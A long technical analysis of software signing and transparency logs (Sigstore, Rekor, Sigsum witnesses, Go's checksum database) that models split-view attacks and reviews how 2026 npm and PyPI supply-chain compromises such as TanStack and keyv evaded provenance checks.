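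Rekor v1 records when it added an entry and signs that time in a *signed entry timestamp*. Sigstore's *Timestamps* identifies two weaknesses. Nobody outside can verify Rekor's internal clock, and the time is not part of the data that Rekor hashes into the tree. The operator could therefore change the time without affecting any root, so no consistency proof would expose the change.

Rekor v2 does not provide timestamps, so the signer must get one from a separate authority. The authority signs a digest of the signature rather than the manifest, because the manifest may be older than the signature. Someone who recovered the discarded key could backdate a signature only with the authority's cooperation or its signing key. Sigstore presents the use of a separate authority as a way to distribute trust, and anyone can run one. But the default authority in Cosign's configuration has the same operator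 as Rekor, so a developer who wants two independent organisations must choose a different authority, and the cluster must accept that authority's key.

Rekor v2 also stores the log as static files and starts a new log each year. It groups incoming entries, so signers wait a few seconds for a response, which includes an inclusion proof. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells signers to keep this proof with the artefact. The announcement also said signers would move to v2 automatically once people had had time to upgrade their verifiers, but Sigstore now plans to keep v1 as the default for its public service "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 requires changes that break older client programs, and the move to quantum-resistant signature algorithms will break them again. Sigstore hopes to limit the disruption by staying with v1.

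Signers can still opt in to v2, which is running in production. NVIDIA has opted in for AICR, one of its command-line tools, according to its *Rekor v2 Signing*. AICR will not sign to v2 without a timestamp authority, because nobody could verify the resulting bundle.

### A log without signatures from authors

The Go programming language uses a log without requiring package authors to sign anything. Go's lockfile, go.sum, can't protect the first download of a package because there is no earlier digest to compare. To fill this gap, Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, designed the *checksum database*, a public server that is in effect a single go.sum file for all public Go packages.

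When a programmer adds a package that is not in the project's lockfile, the go command gets the package's digest from Go's checksum database and checks the download against it, so the download can come from any server. The database keeps its records in a transparency log, so its operator can't quietly change a digest later. The Go Blog explains that even the package's author can't change a published version without detection.

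In *proposal*, the online discussion of the design, Valsorda (posting as FiloSottile) doubted that authentication beyond what the code-hosting site provides would ever become widespread, even if Go required every author to sign. The database protects everyone who uses public packages, even packages whose authors have never heard of signing. It also prevents an attacker from serving one victim a different copy of version 1.4.0 while everyone else gets the real one.

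But an entry in the database shows only that a version has a particular digest. If a thief takes over the author's repository and publishes version 1.4.1 with a backdoor, the database records its digest accurately and every user receives the same backdoor. A Sigstore entry for that release would at least include the identity that signed it. A log like Go's would show the operators of the disconnected cluster that they had the same model as everyone else, but that is little help if the developer made the model only for them.

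### What supporters say a log adds

Supporters of keyless signing point out that a developer with a pinned key has to protect it for years, and that a thief who copies it can use it until every verifier stops accepting it. With Sigstore, a stolen signing key is useless after ten minutes unless a trusted time source backdates signatures for the thief. The developer also does not have to back up a key or pass it on to a successor.

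The thief can still compromise the developer's account or release workflow and get a genuine certificate from Fulcio. In this respect, keyless signing replaces one secret with another. But the account is easier to recover, because once the developer removes the thief's access, the thief can't obtain new certificates, and nobody has to replace a public key on the cluster.

The second benefit is a readable identity. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one interview participant preferred to see that a colleague's public GitHub identity had signed a file rather than keep track of a key. An identity such as "the release workflow in example-lab/example-model" also shows the operators which repository the release should have come from. With a pinned key, they learn this only if the key's owner signs a provenance statement.

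Supporters see the main benefit as making signatures public. NVIDIA says Rekor ensures that nobody can produce a signature and then hide it. A thief can still sign in secret, but a properly configured verifier will reject a signature that isn't in the log. To deceive the cluster, the thief has to add an entry under the developer's identity, with the digest of the malicious manifest. The developer can recognise the attack without a copy of that manifest, because the entry matches no release.

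This evidence may come too late to protect the cluster, which will load the malicious model if the entry and the identity are valid. It is also useless if nobody reads the log. But an attack that would have left evidence on only one machine now leaves a permanent public record, and a thief who uses the same account repeatedly risks discovery each time.

### What adopters report

Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies between November 2023 and February 2024. Thirteen of the 17 said their organisations used Sigstore. The others used PGP, an older container-signing tool called Notary or software developed in-house. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. The most common answers were:

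| Strength | Participants | Difficulty | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 8 | Constraints of the transparency log | 6 |
| Managing signers' identities | 4 | Performance and rate limits | 6 |
| Works with newer technologies | 4 | Technical documentation | 6 |
| Short-lived keys and certificates | 3 | Integration with other tools | 3 |
| Transparency log | 3 | Support and maintenance | 3 |
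| Signatures bundled with provenance | 2 | Cost of running a private instance | 2 |
| Free and open source | 2 | Effort of monitoring the log | 1 |

The paper gives six as the total for performance and rate limits but identifies only five people.

More than six participants praised Sigstore's ease of use, while three praised its log, Rekor. Six had concerns about Rekor, and five of them mentioned privacy. Eight participants used Rekor, and three of them were still running trials. The interviews therefore support the view that keyless signing is less work than managing keys, which was also Larson's reason for moving CPython to Sigstore. They provide much less evidence that organisations choose Sigstore because it makes signatures public.

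Three participants complained about using the log offline or in isolated environments. One said their company had not adopted Rekor because it couldn't prove that an entry was in the log without contacting Rekor. An inclusion proof and a signed checkpoint in the bundle provide that proof offline, so the problem was more with the tools and documentation available at the time than with Merkle trees.

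Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of these opinions are. The researchers recruited participants through organisers of a cloud-computing conference, the in-toto steering committee and personal contacts, and acknowledge that the sample favours Sigstore. One author contributes to Sigstore but did not help design the study or carry out the first analysis. The complaints may be more informative than the praise, since they come from people inclined to like the system.

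### Dependence on login providers

Critics object that Sigstore lets companies such as GitHub and Google decide who can sign. If GitHub issues a false token, Fulcio can't detect that it's false and will issue a certificate to the impostor. The issuer check limits the damage because, if the cluster requires a GitHub workflow, an attacker who controls Google's login service can't produce an acceptable certificate. The false certificate and signature would also appear in the logs.

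This answer is weakest in the case already raised against Sigstore, where one GitHub account controls both the code and the signature. An attacker using that account would leave a log entry that looked routine. Logging makes an attack easier to detect, but it can't replace a second, independent approval. One interviewed practitioner wanted to remove Fulcio as an intermediary and was considering OpenPubkey, which lets people sign directly with identities from a login provider. That would leave one fewer organisation to trust, but the verifier would still depend on the login provider, and OpenPubkey has no transparency log of its own.

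### When the service is down

A developer can't sign with the public Sigstore service while Fulcio or Rekor is unavailable. When Sigstore declared the two services ready for general use, it set an uptime objective of 99.5% and promised engineers on call around the clock. Before that, volunteers ran the public service on a best-effort basis and sometimes reset its data.

An objective of 99.5% allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. If Fulcio and Rekor each used their full allowance at different times, the developer would be unable to sign for about 88 hours a year. An outage at the login provider would add to this. A planned model release can usually wait a few hours, but an urgent security fix may not be able to. If the operators accept unlogged signatures during outages, a thief can pretend that there is an outage.

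Verification makes no call to Rekor, so an outage doesn't affect it. Organisations that sign very large numbers of files are more likely to run into rate limits. One interviewed manager doubted that the public service could provide enough signatures for their company. An organisation can run its own instance, but only two participants had managed to deploy one. A private log also has fewer outsiders to check its operator.

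### Names and addresses in a permanent record

A Rekor entry contains the signature, a digest of the artefact and either a certificate or a public key. It does not contain the model weights, and nobody can reconstruct them from the digest. But anyone who later obtains the manifest can compute its digest and use it to look up when the developer signed the manifest.

Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the certificate also reveals the signer's identity and login provider, which Fulcio includes in it. A person who signs by hand may therefore publish an email address, and a workflow publishes the names of its repository and branch. A laboratory with a private repository called "example-model-2-medical" would disclose the project by signing its first test build. Developers can't have an entry removed afterwards, because deleting it would change the log's root and look like tampering.

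The developer can avoid publishing personal addresses by having a workflow sign, and can give the repository an uninformative name. Neither step hides how often the laboratory signs something. A private log hides this from the public, but removes the public scrutiny that supporters value most. Sigstore's specification also allows a signer to skip the log for privacy and use only a timestamp authority, but a verifier that accepts such signatures loses its protection against secret signatures. Kalu and colleagues recommend designs that disclose entries selectively or redact parts of them.

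A developer who already has a long-lived key can avoid the certificate. Rekor accepts signatures made with such keys, and the entry contains the public key instead of a name.

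## Combining a pinned key with a log proof that needs no network

The cluster can also combine the two methods, accepting a manifest only if it is signed with the developer's pinned key and an accompanying file proves that a log recorded the signature. No certificate authority or login provider is involved. Rekor offers this arrangement as an option, and Sigsum, a smaller free-software log system, requires it.

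### A Sigsum entry and its proof

A 128-byte Sigsum entry contains a 32-byte checksum of the signed data, a 32-byte digest of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature, according to Niels Möller of Glasklar Teknik, a company that runs a Sigsum log. The developer's program sends the log the manifest's digest, and the log hashes that digest again to get the checksum. According to an early draft of Sigsum's design, the extra hash stops people from using the log to publish inappropriate content, because choosing the hash's output would take too much computation. The log stores only a digest of the key so that nobody finds an untrusted key there and relies on it by mistake.

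Unlike a Fulcio certificate, the entry has no field for an email address or a repository name. Anyone who knows the developer's public key can still count the signatures made with it. The log limits spam by requiring submitters to show that they control an internet domain, but the entry does not include the domain.

Sigsum logs never issue promises of later inclusion. The developer waits for the complete proof, which takes about ten seconds in the project's demonstration, and ships it as a small text file beside the manifest. Möller's sample proof has these lines:

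| Line | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `log` | 44ad...22a1 | Digest of the log's public key |
| `leaf` | c0d8...0671, 1c4c...2400 | Digest of the signer's key, and the signature |
| `size`, `root_hash` | 5057, aa82...d7f2 | The checkpoint |
| `signature` | 0a33...f301 | The log's signature on the checkpoint |
| `cosignature` | 6bdf...04e3, 1744717315, bc2c...280a | Digest of a witness's key, the time (15 April 2025) and the witness's signature |
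| `leaf_index`, `node_hash` | 5056, ee77...03ba and others | The inclusion proof |

The file omits the checksum because the cluster computes it from the manifest.

The cluster also needs a *policy*, a file that lists the logs and witnesses it accepts and how many witnesses must have cosigned. Sigsum's *Getting started* compares a verifier without a policy to one without a public key. Its demonstration policy, with names and keys shortened, reads:

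```
log      4644...5fe6
witness  nisse        1c25...ac6c
witness  poc-witness  28c9...5806
witness  witness1     f485...130e
group    quorum-rule 2 nisse poc-witness witness1
quorum   quorum-rule
```

The number 2 in the `group` line means any two of the three witnesses are enough. To verify a release, the cluster checks the developer's signature with the pinned key, recomputes the log's root from the entry and the inclusion proof, and checks the log's signature and the cosignatures on that root. All this happens without a network connection. There is no certificate, so the cluster doesn't have to establish that somebody signed within a ten-minute window.

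### A thief who also controls the log

Suppose a thief has stolen both the developer's private key and the log's. The public log has the eight entries of the earlier toy example, with root 16, and entry 5 records the developer's genuine manifest. The thief signs a malicious manifest, whose entry has the digest 47, and replaces entry 5 with it in a private copy of the log. The copy's root is 44. The thief then uses the log's key to sign a checkpoint with size 8 and root 44, and sends the checkpoint and the malicious files to the cluster.

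The cluster starts from 47, applies the neighbours 60, 92 and 30, and arrives at 44. This matches the checkpoint, and the log's signature on the checkpoint is valid, so the inclusion proof passes. The developer, who reads the public log, still sees root 16 and nothing unusual. The inclusion proof is correct, but for a log that only the cluster has seen. Laurie and colleagues warned about this problem, called a split view, in the Certificate Transparency specification.

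A witness prevents this by storing the last checkpoint it cosigned for each log. It has already cosigned size 8 with root 16, so it won't cosign size 8 with root 44. Before cosigning a larger checkpoint, it requires a consistency proof from the stored one. It doesn't examine the entries, so, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, a witness to a firmware log couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate.

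A more careful thief leaves the eight entries alone and appends the malicious one as a ninth, only in the private copy. Two honest witnesses will cosign this copy because it extends the log they last cosigned, and the cluster will accept it. But those witnesses will then not cosign any public version with a different ninth entry. That leaves only one witness for the public log, which needs two, so other developers stop getting proofs and anyone watching the log can see that it has stalled. To restart it, the thief has to publish the malicious entry.

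This protection requires the people who monitor the log to use the same policy as the cluster. If the developer's monitoring program accepted checkpoints with one cosignature, the stalled log would look healthy. According to a message on Sigsum's mailing list, honest witnesses don't help if the entry is in a log that nobody monitors, so monitors must cover every log that the verifier accepts.

### How many witnesses the thief must corrupt

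Sigsum's design assumes an attacker who controls the developer's secret key and distribution servers, the log's key and servers, and some of the witnesses. The early design draft compares a weaker version of this attacker to the FBI in the San Bernardino case, when it wanted Apple to sign special software for one device. If the device had required a proof of logging, Sigsum would have forced Apple's signature into public view, though it would not have stopped Apple from signing.

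Möller's poster puts the tolerable number of corrupt witnesses at "a few (not too many)". The exact number depends on the policy. Let *n* be the number of witnesses, *k* the number required and *f* the number the thief controls. To keep both a private and a public copy running, the thief needs *k* cosignatures on each, 2*k* in total. An honest witness can contribute one, and a corrupt witness can contribute two, so the thief succeeds if

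(*n* − *f*) + 2*f* ≥ 2*k*, or *f* ≥ 2*k* − *n*

If two of three witnesses must cosign, one corrupt witness is enough for both copies of the log to pass, provided the thief also controls which copy each honest witness sees. The corrupt witness cosigns both copies, one honest witness cosigns the private copy, and the other cosigns the public one. If four of five must cosign, the thief needs three corrupt witnesses. Requiring half the witnesses or fewer gives no protection, since the thief can get enough cosignatures by dividing honest witnesses between the copies.

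Even then, the honest witness that cosigned the private copy can't cosign the public log again, so its cosignatures stop appearing there. Somebody who asks why could obtain its last checkpoint and expose the fork. If the thief controls *k* witnesses, the private copy needs no honest witness, so this clue disappears and the cluster has only the protection of an ordinary pinned key. A log and witnesses that collude without the developer's private key still can't make the cluster accept anything, whereas under keyless signing a corrupt certificate authority can issue a certificate in the developer's name. The proof file also remains on the cluster, and anyone who compares it with the public log can tell from the signatures which log and witnesses vouched for the false version.

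Requiring signatures from every witness would make a fork hardest, but it would also let any one witness block a release. If each of three witnesses is independently unavailable 1% of the time, a rule requiring all three would prevent signing for about 11 days a year, compared with less than three hours a year for a two-of-three rule. When Josefsson asked on Sigsum's mailing list whether his policy should require every witness, another participant advised against it because users should be able to verify the next release with the same policy. As with Rekor, a witness outage doesn't affect verification.

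### Who could hide a signature under other arrangements

Other designs also combine a familiar signature with outside evidence. The table lists what a thief who already has the developer's key or signing account would still need to get a signature accepted without public notice.

| What the cluster requires | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|
| Pinned key alone | Nothing |
| Certificate and timestamp, no log | Nothing |
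| Pinned key and a Rekor entry | Rekor's signing key, or its operator's help |
| Entry in the developer's own private log | Nothing, unless insiders read the log; otherwise control of that log |
| SCITT receipt | The transparency service's key, or its operator's help |
| Sigsum proof with *k* of *n* witnesses | The log's key and at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses |

Sigstore's verification procedure checks only Rekor's signature on the checkpoint, so the eight-entry attack above would succeed for a thief who had both the developer's key and Rekor's. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) explicitly accept this risk in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*. In their system, an organisation runs its own certificate authority and signing service, records each signature in the public Rekor log, and has its servers check the inclusion proof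 before running anything. They assume that enough outside auditors exist to catch a split view, and leave auditing out of their design.

Their most useful addition is a waiting period. Servers refuse an artefact until its log entry reaches a minimum age, which gives the organisation time to notice a signature it didn't make. If the developer checks the log every hour and the cluster waits a day, the developer has at least 23 hours to send a warning. An urgent security fix would also wait a day. The cluster could apply the same rule to a Sigsum proof without a network connection, because each cosignature includes a timestamp.

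Operators can also require entries in several logs, so a thief would have to compromise all of them. The verifier must then count distinct logs rather than entries. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a Sigstore library, that let one compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several. Version 1.2.0 of the library fixed it.

**A timestamp without a log.** An organisation can run a private Sigstore instance with a certificate authority and a timestamp authority but no log. The timestamp authority receives only a digest and doesn't have to publish anything, so a thief using the developer's account can get a valid timestamp without leaving a record the developer could find.

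**A log inside one organisation.** Staff outside the release team could read a laboratory's private log and notice a signature made with a colleague's stolen key. But an intruder with administrator access may control both the log and the release server, and outside customers have to trust the laboratory about what the log contains. *Split-Trust*, a guide from the small project Coproduct, describes how an organisation can run several witnesses of its own on separate systems and require a quorum of them to cosign. The quorum rule can require, for example, one witness from a European pair and one from an American pair. This limits what an intruder on one machine can do, but management can still make every witness cosign a false copy of the log.

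**SCITT receipts.** Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. A signer submits a signed statement to a *transparency service*, which records it and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof that a recipient can check offline. A single receipt has the same weakness as a Rekor proof, since the service could issue it from a private copy of its log. The working group was still meeting in July 2026, according to slides from the IETF (2026).

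### The shortage of independent witnesses

The calculation for witnesses assumes that a thief must corrupt them one at a time. Sigsum (2025) released its first built-in policy with production logs and witnesses in version 0.13.0 of its tools. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, reports that Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN run the two logs, and that they and Tillitis run the three witnesses. All three companies have the same parent. Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses. Until then, a customer who worries about pressure on the parent company should count the three witnesses as close to one.

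Other organisations run witnesses, but mostly not yet for production use:

| Operator | Witnesses | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TrustFabric team | Development and staging | Best effort; production witness in preparation |
| IPng Networks | Testing and staging | Best effort; production witness under construction, no launch date |
| Geomys | Staging | Monitored, but no engineer on call |

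transparency.dev describes the Google witnesses, and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* gives a reason to expect growth: its staging witness has passed load tests with 50,000 logs. A witness stores little and can serve many logs at once, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its own instance runs development software and may well encounter bugs.

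TrustFabric has also placed 15 purpose-built devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, with custodians around the world, which makes it harder to coerce the team into a false cosignature. But the team operates the network, and transparency.dev counts all 15 devices as one *reputational unit*. A fault in their shared software could affect every device, so a policy requiring eight of the 15 is not necessarily stronger than one requiring two of three unrelated companies.

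### More keys, and few users

The cluster pins one public key with minisign but needs six with Sigsum's production policy: the developer's, two for the logs and three for the witnesses. The extra keys can't authorise a release, so a wrong one does less harm than a wrong developer's key. But an attacker who replaces the whole policy can name their own log and witnesses, so the operators should not fetch the policy from the same server as the release. Users of GNU inetutils, a set of network programs, were told to download a policy file with a separate command, and users of the file-encryption program age had to paste one into a terminal.

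Sigsum's built-in policies remove this step because they ship with the tools, and age now uses one. Rudberg says a published policy should not change, and any revision should get a new name, so that old proofs still verify. The operators should still check the cluster's policy directory, because a file there overrides a built-in policy of the same name.

Adoption remains small. Besides age and inetutils, one possible user is a web-integrity project. One of its developers wrote on Sigsum's mailing list that the project was dropping Sigstore so that website administrators could use their own keys and logs, and thought Sigsum would fit. Debian's *SIGSUM-VERIFY(1)* shows that Debian packages the verifier, but its trixie release has version 0.11.2, which predates the built-in production policy. Josefsson complained at the end of 2025 that both Sigstore and Sigsum lacked multiple implementations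 and quantum-resistant options. Sigsum has since released a C verification library alongside its Go tools, although the same project wrote both.

Many existing verifiers will never support log proofs. For these, Sigsum released *sign-if-logged*, a program for the TKey hardware token, in 2026. The token checks the proof and signs only data that a log has already recorded under a chosen policy. The cluster then receives an ordinary Ed25519 or SSH signature and needs no new software. Someone who steals the token still can't use it to sign in secret, but the operators have to trust the developer's claim that the public key belongs to such a token. Since the private key depends on both the policy and the device, a developer who adds a witness to the policy must also give the cluster a new public key.

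## What each method did in recent supply-chain attacks

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Every version had valid provenance, even though the attacker had not stolen a signing key or an npm password. In some other attacks since late 2024, users who checked signatures could have refused the malicious releases. Whether such checks could expose an attack depended mainly on what the attacker controlled at the time of signing.

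### How TanStack's workflow came to publish malware

TanStack used npm's *trusted publishing*, in which a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package. The workflow then presents an OIDC token instead of a stored password, and npm issues an upload credential that expires within minutes. A stolen credential is therefore useful only briefly, but any code that runs inside the workflow can obtain one.

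TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to a workflow that built proposed changes to see how they affected the size of the software. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a *pull request*. The workflow shared a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later builds reuse, with the separate release workflow. The attacker opened a pull request whose code placed malicious files in the cache. Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache, the attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it.

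Almost eight hours later, at 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned cache. TanStack's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malicious code took the OIDC token from the build machine's memory and sent packages to npm directly. The first uploads arrived at 19:20. A second merge had started another run, and by 19:26 each of the 42 packages had two malicious versions.

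Anyone who installed an infected package ran a program that collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. According to OSV's public advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the program also looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral AI. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, says the attack reached it the same day. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

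TanStack had no alert on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. A researcher posted a full description at about 19:50. TanStack says this was 20 minutes after the malicious versions were published, but by its own timeline it was nearer 25 or 30. Withdrawing the packages took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only deprecate most of the malicious versions and wait for npm's security team to remove them, and people could still install them in the meantime.

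### What the attestations recorded

Each attestation was accurate in every field that a careful user would have checked:

| Fact about the build | In the attestation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A GitHub-hosted machine | The same |
| Repository | TanStack/router | The same |
| Workflow and branch | release.yml on main | The same |
| Files restored from the cache | Not recorded | They included the attacker's code |
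| Step that uploaded the package | Not recorded | The publishing step never ran |
| Outcome of the run | Not recorded | Failure |

SLSA acknowledges that a policy requiring exactly this platform, repository and workflow would therefore have accepted all 84 versions. It points out that the outcome of the runs was a better clue, since both failed even though new packages appeared on npm while they were running. An alert for that combination would have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard provenance tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

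Even this clue appeared only because the attacker was careless. TanStack considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the normal publishing step would have run, the packages would have looked cleaner, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The security company StepSecurity described the attestations as SLSA Build Level 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The SLSA project disputes this and puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and authenticated provenance. Level 2 is enough to expose an impostor who registers a similar package name, because they can't produce provenance from the real repository. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in a cache that another uses, alter a later build's environment,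 or reach the platform's signing secrets. TanStack's builds failed all three isolation requirements.

SLSA has an interest in showing that its highest level would have prevented this attack, but its reading of its own specification is sound, and a platform with isolated caches would have stopped the attack. Users still have to find out which level a builder actually reaches, which security professionals got wrong. GitHub's route to Level 3 also requires developers to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users must trust whoever controls the shared one.

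SLSA also recommends *rebuilders*, independent parties who build the same source on their own machines. A build is reproducible if the same source always gives identical bytes. With a reproducible build, a rebuilder of a TanStack package would have got different files from the ones on npm, because the malicious code was in the cache and not in the source.

GitHub closed this attack route in June by giving workflows that outsiders can trigger read-only access to the main branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, GitHub, 2026). But malicious packages with valid provenance kept appearing, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more at the end of August.

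### keyv and an accurate record of malicious source

On 4 August 2026 attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million downloads a week. The security company Aikido told Infosecurity Magazine (*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*) that the attackers added malicious files to the main branch and immediately made a release, which GitHub's build service signed as usual. Because they controlled the account, they didn't need to poison a cache.

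Build Level 3 would not have helped here, because the platform correctly built the source it received. A rebuilder would have reproduced the malware exactly. The attestation led investigators to the source, but a user would have had to read the source to learn that it was malicious. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* argues that people had begun to treat proof of where a package came from as proof of good intent. In September, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* described the same pattern in an MCP server package, which gives AI agents access to outside tools.

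SLSA's Source Track sets requirements for recording how each change entered the source. Using these records, a user could refuse a release unless a second person had reviewed each change. This would stop an attacker who had stolen one maintainer's account, unless that account could also switch off the review rule. It would not help the many packages that have only one maintainer.

Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* describes how the attack then spread by a different method, with a worm that used stolen npm credentials to add malware to every other package the maintainer could publish. Elastic and Infosecurity Magazine both report somewhat over 400 packages in total, while SC Media's commentary gives 1,280. A thief with a stolen npm credential can upload a package, but can't use the credential to obtain a Fulcio certificate in the name of the project's workflow. Where the worm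 had only that credential, a user who required the usual workflow identity would have rejected the upload. Verification could therefore have prevented some of the spread, though not the original keyv release.

### Credentials stolen from builds

On 19 March 2026, two months before the TanStack attack, the hacking group TeamPCP added credential-stealing malware to Trivy, a program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically during their builds, where it can read any secrets available to the build. IT Brew's *Supply-chain attack against open source projects could have big impact* (2026) lists LiteLLM, a library for calling language models from different companies, among the group's other targets. One security executive told IT Brew that the attackers were working through the credentials they had collected.

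IT Brew does not describe how the attackers published the LiteLLM release. It could have carried an attestation from LiteLLM's workflow if they ran that workflow, but not if they uploaded the release from their own machine with a stolen password or token. In either case, the malware that had access to the upload credentials would also have had access to any private signing key stored among the build's secrets.

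In December 2024 attackers poisoned the build cache of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package on PyPI, and released two malicious versions through the project's own workflow. These first two had attestations naming the right repository and workflow. A few days later the attackers uploaded two more versions with a stolen PyPI token that the project had not yet revoked. The later two had no attestations, so anyone comparing them with a normal release could tell that they had come by a different route. PyPI had begun accepting attestations only about a month earlier, and pip did not check them, so the difference helped investigators reconstruct the attack but didn't protect anyone installing the package.

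### Abandoned repository names

An attacker can also obtain a project's publishing identity without breaking into anything. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports a flaw that Bloom Security disclosed in October 2026. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm stored the repository's name, such as example-lab/example-model. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become free for anyone to register. The new owner could then add a workflow file with the expected name and publish the package.

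Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own packages and found more than 1,500 other exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. Bloom says it excluded packages protected by GitHub's block on reusing some popular repository names. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. GitHub, which owns npm, now makes an unused publishing configuration expire after 48 hours and ties a configuration to the repository's permanent identity on its first successful release. In its statement to Help Net Security, GitHub didn't make clear whether this also protects configurations used to publish before the change.

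The attacker's release would have valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Suppose the developer had moved the model's code from example-lab/example-model to example-lab/models. A user whose policy required the new name would reject the release. A user whose policy still required the old name would accept it, because the attacker now owns that name. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number, and Fulcio includes both numbers in its certificates. A policy that checks these numbers would reject the attacker's release under either name.

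### Three controls applied to the cases

The table shows what each control would have added if every user had enforced it. The log policy requires the project's exact repository, workflow and branch. "Detectable afterwards" means users would have accepted the release but the project could have found an unexpected entry in the log.

| Case | Pinned key stored in the build system | Pinned key on a person's hardware token | Log entry with an identity policy |
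|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | No help | Blocked | Detectable afterwards (actual) |
| keyv, original release | No help | Blocked | Detectable afterwards (actual) |
| LiteLLM | No help | Blocked | Blocked if uploaded from outside the workflow; otherwise detectable afterwards |
| Ultralytics, released by its workflow | No help | Blocked | Detectable afterwards (actual) |
| Ultralytics, uploaded with a stolen token | No help | Blocked | Blocked |
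| Abandoned repository name | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked with the new name or permanent number; detectable afterwards with the old name |

The cells marked "actual" are based on attestations that the attackers obtained. All the others are counterfactual. Both pinned-key columns are entirely counterfactual because npm and pip don't check packages against a developer's own key.

Storing the private key for a pinned public key in the build system would have done little against most of these attacks, because the attackers were usually inside the build or could start one. The TanStack attack might have been an exception, because its malware ran during the tests and couldn't have reached a key available only to a separate publishing job. The method would clearly have worked only against the abandoned-name attack, because someone who registers an old repository name doesn't receive the original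 repository's secrets.

The column for hardware tokens is probably too favourable. It is accurate only if the maintainer would have noticed something wrong or had no reason to sign. In the TanStack attack, the malware uploaded packages by itself, so nobody would have touched a token to sign them. But if the tests had passed, a maintainer expecting a release might have signed the poisoned files. To catch them, the maintainer would have needed to compare them with a second build from a clean machine.

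Requiring a person to sign each release also slows down projects that release automatically. TanStack could reduce the work by signing one manifest for all 42 packages, but someone would still have to be present each time. npm has since added a similar safeguard, staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it with a second authentication factor (InfoQ, 2026). This addresses TanStack's complaint that trusted publishing included no review of individual releases. However, users must trust npm to enforce the approval, whereas they can check a token's signature themselves.

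### A test of 25 package managers

None of these controls works if the program installing the package doesn't check anything. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) of Trail of Bits tested how 25 package managers respond when the server they download from is compromised. Ryan installed each one in a container with a sample project and sent its traffic through a program that could alter every download and inserted malicious code into popular packages. The attack succeeded if the sample project ran that code.

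Ryan assumed that the attacker controlled every public-facing server but not private signing keys held elsewhere. He used the latest versions with their default settings and tested projects with and without a lockfile.

| Check | When the package manager performs it | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | For every package | 2 | Go, vcpkg |
| Digest | If the project has a lockfile | 9 | npm, Cargo, uv |
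| Digest | With a lockfile and extra steps | 5 | pip, Conda, Gradle |
| Digest | Not with a lockfile, or lockfiles don't apply | 9 | Maven, Composer, R |
| Signature | By default | 1 | Go |
| Signature | After configuration | 6 | npm, Maven, NuGet |
| Signature | Signatures exist, but the code to check them is missing or incomplete | 9 | pip, uv, Yarn |
| Signature | No signatures are available | 9 | Cargo, Conda, vcpkg |

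Eleven of the 25 package managers detected tampering by default when a lockfile was present, and only two did so for every package. Go was the only one to check signatures without configuration, thanks to its public checksum database. Nine of the package managers, including pip, already have signatures available but lack working code on the user's side to check them.

The test doesn't show that better checking would have stopped the attacks above. Ryan simulated a server that changes packages after the developer has uploaded them, but npm delivered TanStack's malicious packages exactly as it received them, so their digests were correct. Ryan tested this kind of attack because attackers may turn to servers if developers' accounts and builds become harder to break into.

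Configuring a check isn't always enough either. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an incident that same May at Nx, a maker of build tools. Nx had set its package manager to reject packages less than seven days old, but had pinned it to a version that predated the setting and ignored it without warning. A contributor installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published, and the credentials it stole contributed to a malicious Nx release a week later.

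### How much of the failure was missing verification

The signatures on TanStack's packages and the original keyv release were valid and came from the expected identities, so better verification would not have protected the users who installed them. The weakness was that a single automated workflow or one person's account could authorise a release. A pinned key kept in the build system has the same weakness, so replacing Sigstore with such a key would have removed the public record without adding any protection.

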